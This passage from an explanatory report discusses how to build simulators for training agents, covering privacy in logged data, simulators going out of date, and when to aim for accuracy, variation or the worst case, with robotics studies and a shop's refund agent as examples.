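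Making simulators more accurate can put customers' privacy at risk, because the logs used contain names, addresses and payment details. Deleting these can also remove what made a case difficult, such as a misspelt surname. Consistently replacing each name with an invented one keeps more of the difficulty, but an unusual list of purchases may still identify a customer. Li and colleagues' method needs fewer real records, though its sample conversations may be private too.

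Simulators also go out of date. Bjelonic and colleagues note that temperature and ageing change the values they estimated. Similarly, a payment company can change its responses overnight. Aljalbout and colleagues describe a trend towards repeating the estimates with data from each round of real tests. The shop could do something similar by running the same harmless lookups on its real and simulated tools every night and comparing the results.

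### Choosing between accuracy, variation and the worst case

It is better to simulate accurately anything that a developer can measure and that stays roughly the same, and to vary whatever changes from one case to the next. *AdaDexTrack* (2026), a study of object handling with a robot hand, does both. The researchers estimated the stiffness and damping of the robot's joints and varied them only slightly in training, but they varied the weight and friction of the objects widely. They also put high-friction tape on the fingertips and the objects, which made the real task easier. For the refund agent, the shop should copy its order system as exactly as it can and vary the customers.

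Accuracy also matters more in some parts of a simulator than in others. A shop's simulator can get the colour of a web page wrong, but not the meaning of "pending". *Real2Worlds2Real* (2026), which builds simulated worlds from observations of real ones, stresses accurate geometry for whatever is critical to the task. It attributes part of its method's advantage over further real-world training to the wider range of object positions a simulator can offer.

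A worst-case objective makes sense for a few plausible conditions whose frequency nobody can estimate and in which failure is expensive or permanent. One example is a payment that goes through even though its confirmation is lost. Even then, the shop should first require an idempotency key for every refund, which prevents duplicate refunds however the agent was trained.
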